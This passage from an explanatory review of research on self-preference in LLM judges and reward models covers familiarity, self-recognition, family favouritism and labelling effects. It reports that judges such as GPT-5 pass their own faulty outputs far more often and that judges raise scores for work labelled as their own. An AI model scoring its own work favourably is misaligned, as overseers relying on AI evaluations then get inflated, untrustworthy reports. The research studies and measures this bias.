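|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8 | 32.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

The smallest judge, which had the largest bias when measured against gold judgments, was effectively guessing. Larger judges voted for inferior answers less often, but they improved faster on other models' answers than on their own, so the excess grew with size. It also grew on MMLU, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B.

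Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, including both 2025 papers described above, using a total of 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 51 percent of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' general uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference.

The judges varied widely around those averages. On MATH500, self-preference fell by an average of 98.8 percent, but seven of the 11 judges had reductions of more than 100 percent because they chose other models' wrong answers more often than their own. These offset the judges that still favoured themselves. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1 percent of the time and for other models' 34.1 percent, an excess of 20 points that was statistically significant, though based on only 20 questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, an excess of 9.4 points on 29 questions narrowly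 missed significance, so losing significance does not always mean that an effect has disappeared.

Another model's wrong answer might also be more obviously wrong than the judge's. To check, Roytburg and colleagues compared the judge's wrong answers only with answers that reached the same wrong conclusion. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, Qwen2.5-32B still favoured its own answers by 11.8 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The preference must therefore come from the reasoning or the wording. Familiarity is one possible cause, and these results are the study's best evidence that something other than difficulty affects the judges' preferences.

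Even this baseline cannot detect a general preference for machine-written text. Both wrong answers come from language models, so the subtraction cancels any credit the judge gives to all such text.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues had twelve newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B, write outputs and then judge all of them against single criteria instead of comparing them in pairs. For IFEval, the judges checked whether outputs followed instructions. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they predicted whether a program would pass a given test, across 5,685 tests.

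They measure self-preference with the ratio described earlier, here called the overestimation ratio. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30 of the 100 criteria that its own outputs failed, 10 of the 100 that one unrelated model's outputs failed, and 60 of the 200 that another unrelated model's outputs failed. Its rate for itself is 30 percent and its average rate for the others is 20 percent (the mean of 10 and 30), so the ratio is 1.5.

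On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were close to 1 and few were statistically distinguishable from it. A lenient judge's ratio cannot rise far above 1. Gemma-4B, for example, passed 95.8 percent of other models' failures, so its ratio of 1.03 could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own. A ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a lenient judge is unbiased.

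Ratios on LiveCodeBench varied much more, from 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B to 5.97 for the open model GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38 percent. Programs by unrelated models failed 17,722 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 252 of them, an average of 1.9 percent per model. Dividing 38 by 1.9 gives the ratio of about 20. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct. Its own programs failed so rarely that the 128 errors lowered its accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points across nearly 70,000 verdicts.

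GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot. Its programs passed 94 percent of their tests, so those that failed were probably nearly right, while weak models fail in obvious ways. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between about 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. They also compared GPT-5 with one capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, with wide margins of error. Difficulty explains much, but not all, of GPT-5's original ratio of 20.

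Checkable answers remove the quality confound, but GPT-5 may still pass its own incorrect programs because it repeats a mistake, rather than because it prefers its own code. If it misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread the problem in the same way when judging, and conclude that the program is correct. A related model might share the misreading, which would help explain why GPT-5 also passed GPT-oss-120B's failures at about 12 times the usual rate. On this account, neither the authorship nor the predictability of the code affects the verdict.

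### Shifts in medical scores

HealthBench criteria, such as whether a medical answer communicates clearly, are more subjective and have no answer key. Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority vote of five large judges from different families. To find how far each judge shifted each model's score, they subtracted the score based on this vote from the score the judge gave, then subtracted the judge's average deviation to remove general leniency.

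Gemma-4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. Either increase could change a model's place in a ranking. But five of the 12 judges scored themselves slightly lower than their general leniency would predict. Six other judges also overrated Gemma-4B's answers, by 3 to 5 points, so self-preference explains only part of its increase.

The result for GPT-5 may be an underestimate. The five voters included GPT-oss-120B, so errors it shares with GPT-5 could enter the reference. When Pombal and colleagues left the judge's own model family out of the vote, GPT-5's overestimation ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

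Judges were also more likely to favour themselves on criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health than on criteria about accuracy. This is consistent with a preference having more influence where the standard is vague. However, self-preference did not clearly differ between criteria about following instructions and criteria about accuracy.

### A direct test of familiarity

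Pombal and colleagues then tested whether perplexity explains self-preference. For each of the nine judges with public weights, they sorted all 12 models' outputs into four equal-sized groups by perplexity under that judge, and recalculated the overestimation ratio within each group. If judges favour their own outputs only because those outputs are predictable, the ratio should be close to 1 when the other models' outputs are equally predictable.

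They also asked each judge whether it had written each output, and calculated separate ratios for its own outputs that it recognised and those it did not. The table shows both results alongside the simple average of the nine judges' overall ratios.

| Benchmark | All outputs | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own output, recognised | Own output, not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
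| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

On LiveCodeBench, the ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter was still 1.48 (95 percent interval 1.10 to 2.61), which is evidence that familiarity is not the whole explanation. Familiarity may be part of it, since the ratio is lower than the overall average, but GPT-oss-120B alone accounts for much of that average. On HealthBench, the ratio of 1.03 was statistically above 1, but these nine judges showed almost no self-preference on average. The IFEval result fits the familiarity hypothesis, although the effect there was small to begin with.

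Outputs within groups this coarse are not equally predictable. Suppose the lowest quarter runs from a perplexity of 1.2 to 2.0, and the judge's own outputs average 1.3 while the others average 1.8. Its own outputs are still 0.33 nats per token more predictable, so the ratio could stay above 1 even if familiarity were the only cause. The higher quarters help little because the judges' own outputs rarely fall there. In the third quarter on LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 17.6, with an interval from 0 to 44. A statistical model using each output's exact perplexity would be a stronger test.

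The ratios also don't measure whether judges wrongly pass other models' outputs more often when those outputs are predictable. A judge could be strongly biased towards familiar text, whoever wrote it, and still have a ratio of 1 within each group. GPT-5, which had the highest overall ratio on both LiveCodeBench and HealthBench, is missing from the test because its probabilities are not public.

The results differed more clearly by whether the judge recognised the output as its own. On LiveCodeBench, judges passed their own failed outputs at 1.88 times the usual rate when they recognised them and 0.72 times the usual rate when they did not. The difference was smaller on HealthBench and within the margin of error on IFEval.

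This still doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A judge model may label a program as its own because it rates the program as correct, in which case the same assessment produces both the label and the preference. The model may also recognise its own text partly by how predictable the text is. Separating these explanations requires changing a model's ability to recognise its own text, for example by fine-tuning.

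Self-preference was also related to length. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for all 12 judges rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own programs to 5.32 for the longest. Mistakes in long programs are probably harder to find, so this may be another effect of difficulty.

### Reasoning and committees

Reasoning before the verdict lets a judge check an answer instead of relying on a first impression. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. On MBPP+, the rate for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 50.2 percent to 30.1 percent when it reasoned briefly, and a version trained for long reasoning had a rate of 5.4 percent. The improvement on MMLU was smaller. Part of the long-reasoning version's lower rate could come from the answers being judged, because it wrote its own and made different mistakes.

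Later results are less encouraging. Roytburg and colleagues used other models' wrong answers as the baseline and found that reasoning reduced self-preference for some judges and increased it for others. Pombal and colleagues found that on IFEval, a high reasoning setting raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84 to 92 percent but also raised its overestimation ratio from 0.98 to 1.63. The ratio can rise even when reasoning reduces a judge's errors on both its own outputs and other models' outputs, if it removes a larger share of the errors on other models' outputs.

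Committees had a larger effect on code. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges, one from each family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 judging alone passed its own failures at 20.15 times the rate for unrelated models, while the committee passed GPT-5's failures at 4.18 times that rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the five changes was statistically significant.

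The committee's ratios also give a rough idea of how much the difficulty of seeing a mistake matters. They were 0.41 for Gemma-27B's failures and 0.48 for Llama 4 Maverick's. The committee had no obvious reason to be harsh towards these two models, so their mistakes were probably easier to see than GPT-5's. If difficulty accounts for most of the 4.18, GPT-5's own preference multiplies the rate by about another 5 (20.15 / 4.18), near the lower end of the range from the one-to-one comparisons.

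Pombal and colleagues attribute the committees' success mainly to accurate members. In their regression, more accurate members had higher ratios. But the regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the committee's vote, so it doesn't establish their explanation.

Majority voting works best when judges make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues tested whether they do by looking at IFEval criteria that all 12 models had failed. The right verdict on these is always "fail", so judges can agree beyond chance only by wrongly passing the same outputs. Krippendorff's alpha among the five judges was 0.31 on these criteria and 0.15 on the equivalent LiveCodeBench tests. The judges therefore share some errors, and a majority vote will keep many of them.

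## Panels of judges and writers from related model families

If LLM judges favour text because they can predict it easily, they should also favour text by related models, which they usually predict well too. Pombal and colleagues found that on programming problems, GPT-5 passed failed programs far more often when a related model had written them than when other models had. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers use crossed designs, in which judges from several families all rate answers from those same families and no judge rates its own. Because the judges read the same answers, the quality of the answers alone cannot explain their disagreements.

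### Comparing judges on the same writer

Awuni and colleagues built a crossed panel from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. They collected the families' answers to 194 prompts and had a judge from each family compare every pair of answers in both orders. With six pairs per prompt, two orders and four judges, this gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. An answer earned one point for a win, half a point for a tie and nothing for a loss, averaged over the two orders. The table shows the averages as percentages. The last column can be calculated from the first, because each judge's scores for the four families must average 50.

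| Writer's family | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other judges | Average score its own judge gave the other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 48.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 48.6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 50.1 |

Comparing the scores a judge gives its own family and other families can mislead when the families' answers differ in quality. The Qwen judge looks strongly biased because it scored its own family 16.0 points higher than the others (62.0 − 46.0), while the Yi judge looks fair, with a difference of −0.4 (49.7 − 50.1). But the other judges also gave Qwen's answers the highest scores and Yi's the lowest. The Qwen judge's 16.0 points therefore include credit that Qwen probably deserved, and the Yi judge's favouritism doesn't show in its difference because Yi's answers were weaker.

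Awuni and colleagues instead compare different judges' scores for the same family. Qwen's answers scored 62.0 with the Qwen judge and 54.4 with the others, and Yi's scored 49.7 and 42.1. Both differences are 7.6 points, so the two judges favoured their own families equally. In simplified form, the two measures are:

difference within one judge's scores = 4/3 × (writer's strength + judge's preference for its family)

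difference between judges = 4/3 × judge's preference for its family

A writer's strength is the same whichever model judges it, so it cancels out in the second measure. The factor of 4/3 appears because any points a judge adds to one family come from the others. If a judge gives its own family 3 extra points, the other three families lose an average of 1 point each, which makes a difference of 4 points.

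The first measure correlated at 0.95 with the families' ability, estimated from their wins across the panel, and the second at −0.24. Correlations across only four families are weak evidence by themselves, but the equations explain why the first is so high.

All four model families scored higher with a judge from their own family, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). The average gain was 6.7 points (95 percent interval 5.3 to 8.4). Part of this gain arises because judges give lower scores to their relatives' rivals. Families averaged 55.1 with their own judge and 48.3 with the others, while a judge with no relatives in the panel would give them an average of 50. The advantage over such a neutral judge is about 5 points.

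The lift was positive in every version of the analysis, but its size depended on the prompts and the judges. It was 3.9 points on prompts from WildBench, a set of real users' requests, and 3.7 when Awuni and colleagues removed the Qwen judge. Adjusting for the preferences of two human annotators did not reduce it, but that check is fairly weak because the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

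Comparing judges controls for a writer's average quality, but not for a match between a family's strengths and the qualities its judge weights most. If Qwen models write unusually accurate answers and the Qwen judge gives accuracy more weight than the other judges do, Qwen will get a lift even if the judge doesn't favour its style. Like the gold judgments, the comparison misses any preference that all the judges share, such as one for predictable text.

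The order of the answers in the prompt was a larger problem than model family. Judges picked a different winner in 55.4 percent of cases when the order changed. Random errors cannot explain this rate, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time will contradict itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50 percent. The Gemma judge reversed its choice in 78.8 percent of cases, the rate expected if it chose the first answer about 88 percent of the time regardless of the text.

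Averaging over both orders counts a pair as a tie when the judge reverses its choice. This removes the advantage of appearing first, but also hides any family preference the judge had in those cases. Among pairs where the judge chose the same answer both times, the lift was 21.1 points. This is not a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a selected set with far more from Qwen than from Gemma, but it suggests that more consistent judges could show a larger lift.

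Even a lift of 6.7 points could matter on a leaderboard. Awuni and colleagues compared it with the gaps between neighbouring systems in the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares each system's answers with those of a baseline. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points. But the lift is a different quantity from a win rate against a fixed baseline, and a family preference can change the order of two systems only if the judge is more closely related to one of them.

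### How much of the lift likelihood accounts for

Text from models in a judge's own family was easier for the judge to predict, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for text from other families. To see how closely this difference tracked the judges' preference for their own family, Awuni and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts how much support an answer gets from a judge. The regression included whether the judge and writer were related, and controlled for the writer's overall strength and the answer's length and style.

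In this model, the coefficient for a related judge was 0.299, which means that a related judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35 percent. Awuni and colleagues then added the answer's likelihood advantage, which is how much more predictable it was to the judge than its rival. The family coefficient fell to 0.116, the 61 percent reduction mentioned earlier, which corresponds to about 12 percent higher odds. The remaining preference was still statistically significant.

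These results do not show that familiarity causes 61 percent of the family preference. In a logistic regression, adding a predictor can change the other coefficients even when it is unrelated to the other predictors, so 0.299 and 0.116 are not on exactly the same scale. A more serious problem is the possible common cause described earlier, such as a shared preference for one style of answer. If there is such a cause, likelihood would account for much of the family coefficient without influencing the verdict.

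Familiarity could also account for more than 61 percent of the effect. Awuni and colleagues calculated likelihood from only the first 400 characters of each answer, perhaps 70 words. If the rest of a long answer is more or less predictable than its opening, this measure of familiarity is inaccurate, and an inaccurate measure usually makes familiarity appear to explain less of the effect than it does.

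In the regression, a likelihood advantage of one standard deviation raised an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.142 when it came from an unrelated family and by 0.152 when it came from a related one. Judges therefore tended to choose the more predictable answer whether or not it came from a related family, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. However, the regression controlled only for each family's average strength, so judges may have preferred the more predictable answers because those answers were better.

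### Family preference after adjusting for human ratings

Human ratings of every answer provide a more direct adjustment for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts, mostly questions and requests for summaries. Three trained people rated every answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and the same nine models rated them too. The researchers then fitted this equation, leaving out a term for the quality being rated:

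judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference + noise

Each judge has its own leniency and slope, so a judge that is generous to every answer, or uses a narrower range of scores than people do, doesn't appear biased. The self-preference term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term applies only to answers from other models in its family.

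GPT and Claude judges scored answers from their own model family higher than answers from other families with the same human rating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such preference, which is roughly consistent with the small score increase for Llama in the crossed panel. The effects were small in absolute terms, but so were the differences between models. Most averages fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the size of the self-preference.

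The human raters' agreement was low by one measure (an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), partly because most answers got similar high scores. Some of the family preference found in the regression may therefore reflect real differences in quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they used other LLMs' ratings as the standard, so errors peculiar to the human raters are unlikely to explain the results. Controlling for length made almost no difference.

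Checks on newer models have given mixed results. In *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of how users experience AI assistants, GPT-5.2 gave other GPT-5 models win rates of 76 to 83 percent against strong rivals. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred its own answers to GPT-5.1's more than 74 percent of the time, but Claude Opus 4.7 tended to underrate Claude models. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety, adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each writer was. Judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were modestly more lenient towards their own family's models, but this barely affected the comparison between models.

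Other checks found little or no favouritism. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, GPT-5.5 scored 52.6 percent with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 51.2 percent with a Claude judge and 55.2 percent with GLM-5, an open model from a third developer. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) found the opposite of a family preference when judges scored summaries of business projects. A GPT judge scored Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 18.2 points higher than an agent running on a GPT model, while a Claude judge scored it 12.2 points higher.

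Judges can even favour their own output on one score but not on another in the same experiment. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judge their own and each other's explanations of how parts of a neural network work. For task accuracy, GPT-5.4's explanations got 0.73 from GPT-5.4 and 0.67 from Gemini, while Gemini's got 0.85 from GPT-5.4 and 0.90 from Gemini. Each judge scored its own explanations 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did. For the quality of the descriptions, Gemini was more lenient overall, scoring GPT-5.4's descriptions 0.10 higher and its own 0.07 higher than GPT-5.4 did, so neither judge favoured itself once that leniency is set aside.

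The strongest preferences among these newer judges appeared where the standard was most subjective, although the studies also differ in their models and methods.

### Similar models from different families

A developer's name is a crude guide to how similar two models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

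similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time on questions with ten options. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 81 percent of questions, nearly always because both were right. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give each option, so it also reflects how confident they are.

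Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to the same questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Llama had done better, with 51 percent against Qwen2.5-7B's 41 percent. Across all the models, a model's similarity to a judge had an average correlation of 0.84 with the score that judge gave it. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

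A judge from another developer is therefore not necessarily independent. But this experiment is poor evidence that judges prefer familiar wording. Judges tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves, and Goel and colleagues measured similarity by such shared answers, not by how easily the judge could predict a similar model's text.

### Models trained on a relative's answers

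A judge can also favour a model from a different family if that model learned from a model in the judge's family. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the stronger model overrates its student when acting as a judge.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The students started from a version of Mistral that had only had pretraining, so they differed only in whose answers they had learned from. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. The preference leakage score is the average of this figure for the two teachers in a pair:

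excess = (win rate from own teacher − average of both teachers' win rates) / average of both teachers' win rates

If GPT-4o gives its student a 60 percent win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40 percent, the average is 50 percent. GPT-4o's figure exceeds that average by 10 points, or 20 percent of the average. Both teachers judge the same answers, so the students' average quality largely cancels out, as in the crossed panel.

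For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6 percent over two benchmarks. If the students were equally good, each would have a win rate of about 62 percent when its own teacher judged and 38 percent when the other teacher did. The score was 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini but −0.1 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero means the two teachers rated the students similarly, and teachers with similar preferences would do so even if both were biased.

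The preference weakened as the judge became more distant from the teacher. When Li and colleagues kept the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash but used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, the score fell to 8.9 percent. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it fell to 2.8 percent. The older judges may also have been less able to tell the answers apart, which would lower the score regardless of their relation to the teacher.

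The judges could favour their students' answers without recognising them. When asked directly, they identified those answers no better than chance. A small classifier, however, could tell the three students apart 82.4 percent of the time, so the students had evidently learned recognisable habits from their teachers.

To find out which of the student's habits mattered, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers before they were judged. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the leakage score was 17.5 percent without rewriting. It fell to 9.0 percent when Qwen changed the style, 9.8 percent when it changed the format and 11.2 percent when it changed the wording. For the Llama and Gemini pair, changing the wording hardly changed the score. These tests cannot separate the three features cleanly, because any rewrite also replaces some of the student's habits with Qwen's.

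The students all shared Mistral's pretraining, so a judge's preference for one over another must come from their later training on 30,000 answers. This fits a preference for text that is predictable to the judge, since the students presumably learned to write more like their teachers, but Li and colleagues did not measure the text's likelihood under the judge.

### Reward models

Reward models are well suited to studying the influence of pretraining. Developers build each one by further training an existing language model (the base model), so researchers can train several on the same preference data and vary only the base model.

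*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu, a family of open assistants. The researchers ranked eight language models' answers to each of 977 prompts by reward. Each group of reward models ranked its own base model's answers slightly higher than the other groups did. This again compares judges on the same writer, so differences in quality between writers do not matter. The pattern also held when the researchers separated the reward models by preference data.

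Shared pretraining cannot fully explain this result either. Tulu reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than Llama reward models did, even though the smaller Tulu and Llama models behind many of these reward models both started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their post-training.

Reward models can still carry biases from the pretraining of their base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Of two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Llama favoured "Freedom". Across ten reward models, those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, and those built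 on Llama did the same for words about achievement. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

Christian and colleagues then looked at the probabilities that two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to the same kinds of words. They found the same difference between the families, including the reversal, even in versions that had only been pretrained. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference reappeared and was hard to remove with more data. This is the most direct evidence that the probabilities a model assigns after pretraining are related to the scores it later gives. But the answers were single words, so choosing a word also meant choosing an opinion. The study does not show that a reward model gives higher scores to predictable prose when two answers say the same thing.

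Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested full-length answers. They scored 4,800 answers by 24 models with five reward models, and calculated each answer's likelihood under ten language models. Because some text is easy for every model to predict, they used a relative measure:

relative likelihood = log-likelihood per byte under one model − median log-likelihood per byte under the other nine

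They divided by bytes because the models split text into tokens differently. A high value means the answer is more typical of that model's style than of the others'. The table shows the rank correlation between this measure and the reward for three of the language models.

| Reward model | Its own base model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
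| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 | −0.12 |
| DeBERTa | not tested | 0.18 | 0.16 |

All five reward models most favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, although none was built on it. Their scores correlated more weakly with how typical the text was of their own base model, and one of these correlations was slightly negative. If reward models mainly favoured text typical of their own base model, the second column should have the highest numbers.

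Most of the correlations were small. Their average absolute values across the ten language models ranged from 0.08 to 0.12, or about 1 percent of the variation in reward ranks. Even the largest correlation, 0.37, corresponds to about 14 percent. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learned to favor certain styles from their preference data, which contains many answers by Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Quality is another possible explanation, because the analysis did not control for it. Text typical of Llama 2, an older and weaker model, may have received low rewards because it was worse. And since the measure subtracts how predictable the text is to other models, it cannot detect a preference for text that all of them predict well.

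A reward model can also be more useful when it resembles the model it trains. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same version of Tulu, which started with an average score of 54.1 on a set of benchmarks. Good reward models from the Tulu lineage, trained on matching data, raised that score to between 59.5 and 60.7. Reward models built on Llama's own assistant were more accurate in separate tests, but Tulu scored only between 54.5 and 56.4 after training with them. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend building the reward model from the same lineage as the model in training. That pairing also risks amplifying any preferences the two models share.

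## Experiments that separate familiarity from other causes

A judge might favour text from its own model family because the text is familiar, or for other reasons, such as shared mistakes or shared standards of good writing. Comparing existing answers cannot fully separate these causes, so some researchers have retrained the judge, relabelled the text or removed the generated wording.

### Training judges to recognise their own text

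The main alternative explanation to familiarity is self-recognition, the idea that a judge prefers its own text because it identifies the text as its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this by making judges better at recognising their own text. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then read an article with two summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, it was asked which summary it had written and which it preferred. The recognition and preference scores are the average probabilities the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

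They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the first question, using 500 articles from one dataset, and tested them on articles they had not trained on. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5.

| Training task | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
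|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Own summary, XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Own summary, CNN | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Longer summary, XSUM | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Longer summary, CNN | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| More vowels, CNN | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Self-preference rose almost exactly as much as self-recognition, including on the dataset the model had not trained on. The control models showed the same relationship, which Panickssery and colleagues take as evidence that no side effect of fine-tuning could explain the trend.

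The controls also suggest that a model trained to pick its own summary may simply apply the same rule when asked which summary it prefers. After learning to pick the longer CNN summary, GPT-3.5 gave its own summary a probability of only 0.17 when asked which it had written and 0.19 when asked which it preferred. It had probably learned to pick the longer summary whatever the question was. The prompts for all these tasks are nearly identical and end with a choice between "1" and "2", so a rule learned on one task could carry over to another.

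Having GPT-3.5 rate one summary at a time from 1 to 5 gives a better test, because copying an answer rule is a less likely explanation for the results. The researchers divided its rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings of that summary and a human-written one. On XSUM, this share rose from 0.53 to 0.75 after recognition training on XSUM, which is equivalent to rating its own summaries about three times as high as the human ones. The share was 0.52 after length training and 0.62 after readability training, so recognition training had the largest effect.

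The results for Llama 2 are much less clear. Training it to give random answers raised its preference score on CNN from 0.51 to 0.75, and recognition training hardly changed its separate ratings.

Recognition training could also have changed familiarity. It rewarded the model only for the final "1" or "2", not for predicting the words of the summaries, so it did not directly make the model's own summaries more predictable. But the same weights predict both the answer and the words of the summaries, and the study did not measure perplexity before and after training. If perplexity barely changed, greater familiarity cannot have caused the jump in preference.

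Familiarity could still be involved in another way. Low perplexity is a good clue that a summary is the model's own, so training may have taught the judge to rely on it more. In the linear model given earlier, familiarity would stay the same while b, the number of points the judge adds per nat, would grow. This experiment cannot distinguish a larger b from stronger self-recognition.

### Changing the author's label

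Labels can change a text's apparent authorship without retraining the judge or altering the text. Panickssery and colleagues named the source after each summary, either correctly or with the names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with swapped names, so it favoured whichever summary carried its name. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the names only lowered the preference from 0.94 to 0.89, so something in the summaries affected GPT-4's choice far more than the label did. That could be familiarity or quality.

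*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* goes further and removes generated wording altogether. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were each given the same 200 ready-made sentences describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for a single story, and repeated the task 30 times. Nobody wrote the stories, so the same ten models rated the 300 selections themselves, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

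The models had recognisable tastes. A simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. Seven of the ten judges also gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. To account for this, the researchers fitted a model with separate terms for each judge's severity and each selector's quality:

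score = judge's severity + selector's quality + self-preference + noise

The self-preference term fell from 0.18 points with all ten judges to 0.003 when the researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Those two had put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every quality. Leaving them out is reasonable, because a judge that gives nearly everything the same score will seem to favour its own selections if other judges rate them poorly. An analysis that kept all ten judges and allowed self-preference to vary by judge also found no significant average effect. However, self-preference varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points, so an average near zero may hide some judges that favour their own selections and others that rate theirs too low.

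In a second experiment, the judges rated selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half the labels were true. The "your own selection" label raised the average score by 0.43 points over the other label, regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for selections labelled as another model's, by 0.34 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for those labelled as its own, by 0.28 points.

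The researchers repeated the labelling test with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised scores for novelty by 0.24 points but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12. General leniency therefore cannot fully explain the label's effect. Perhaps judges associate work by language models, or their own work, with particular strengths and weaknesses.

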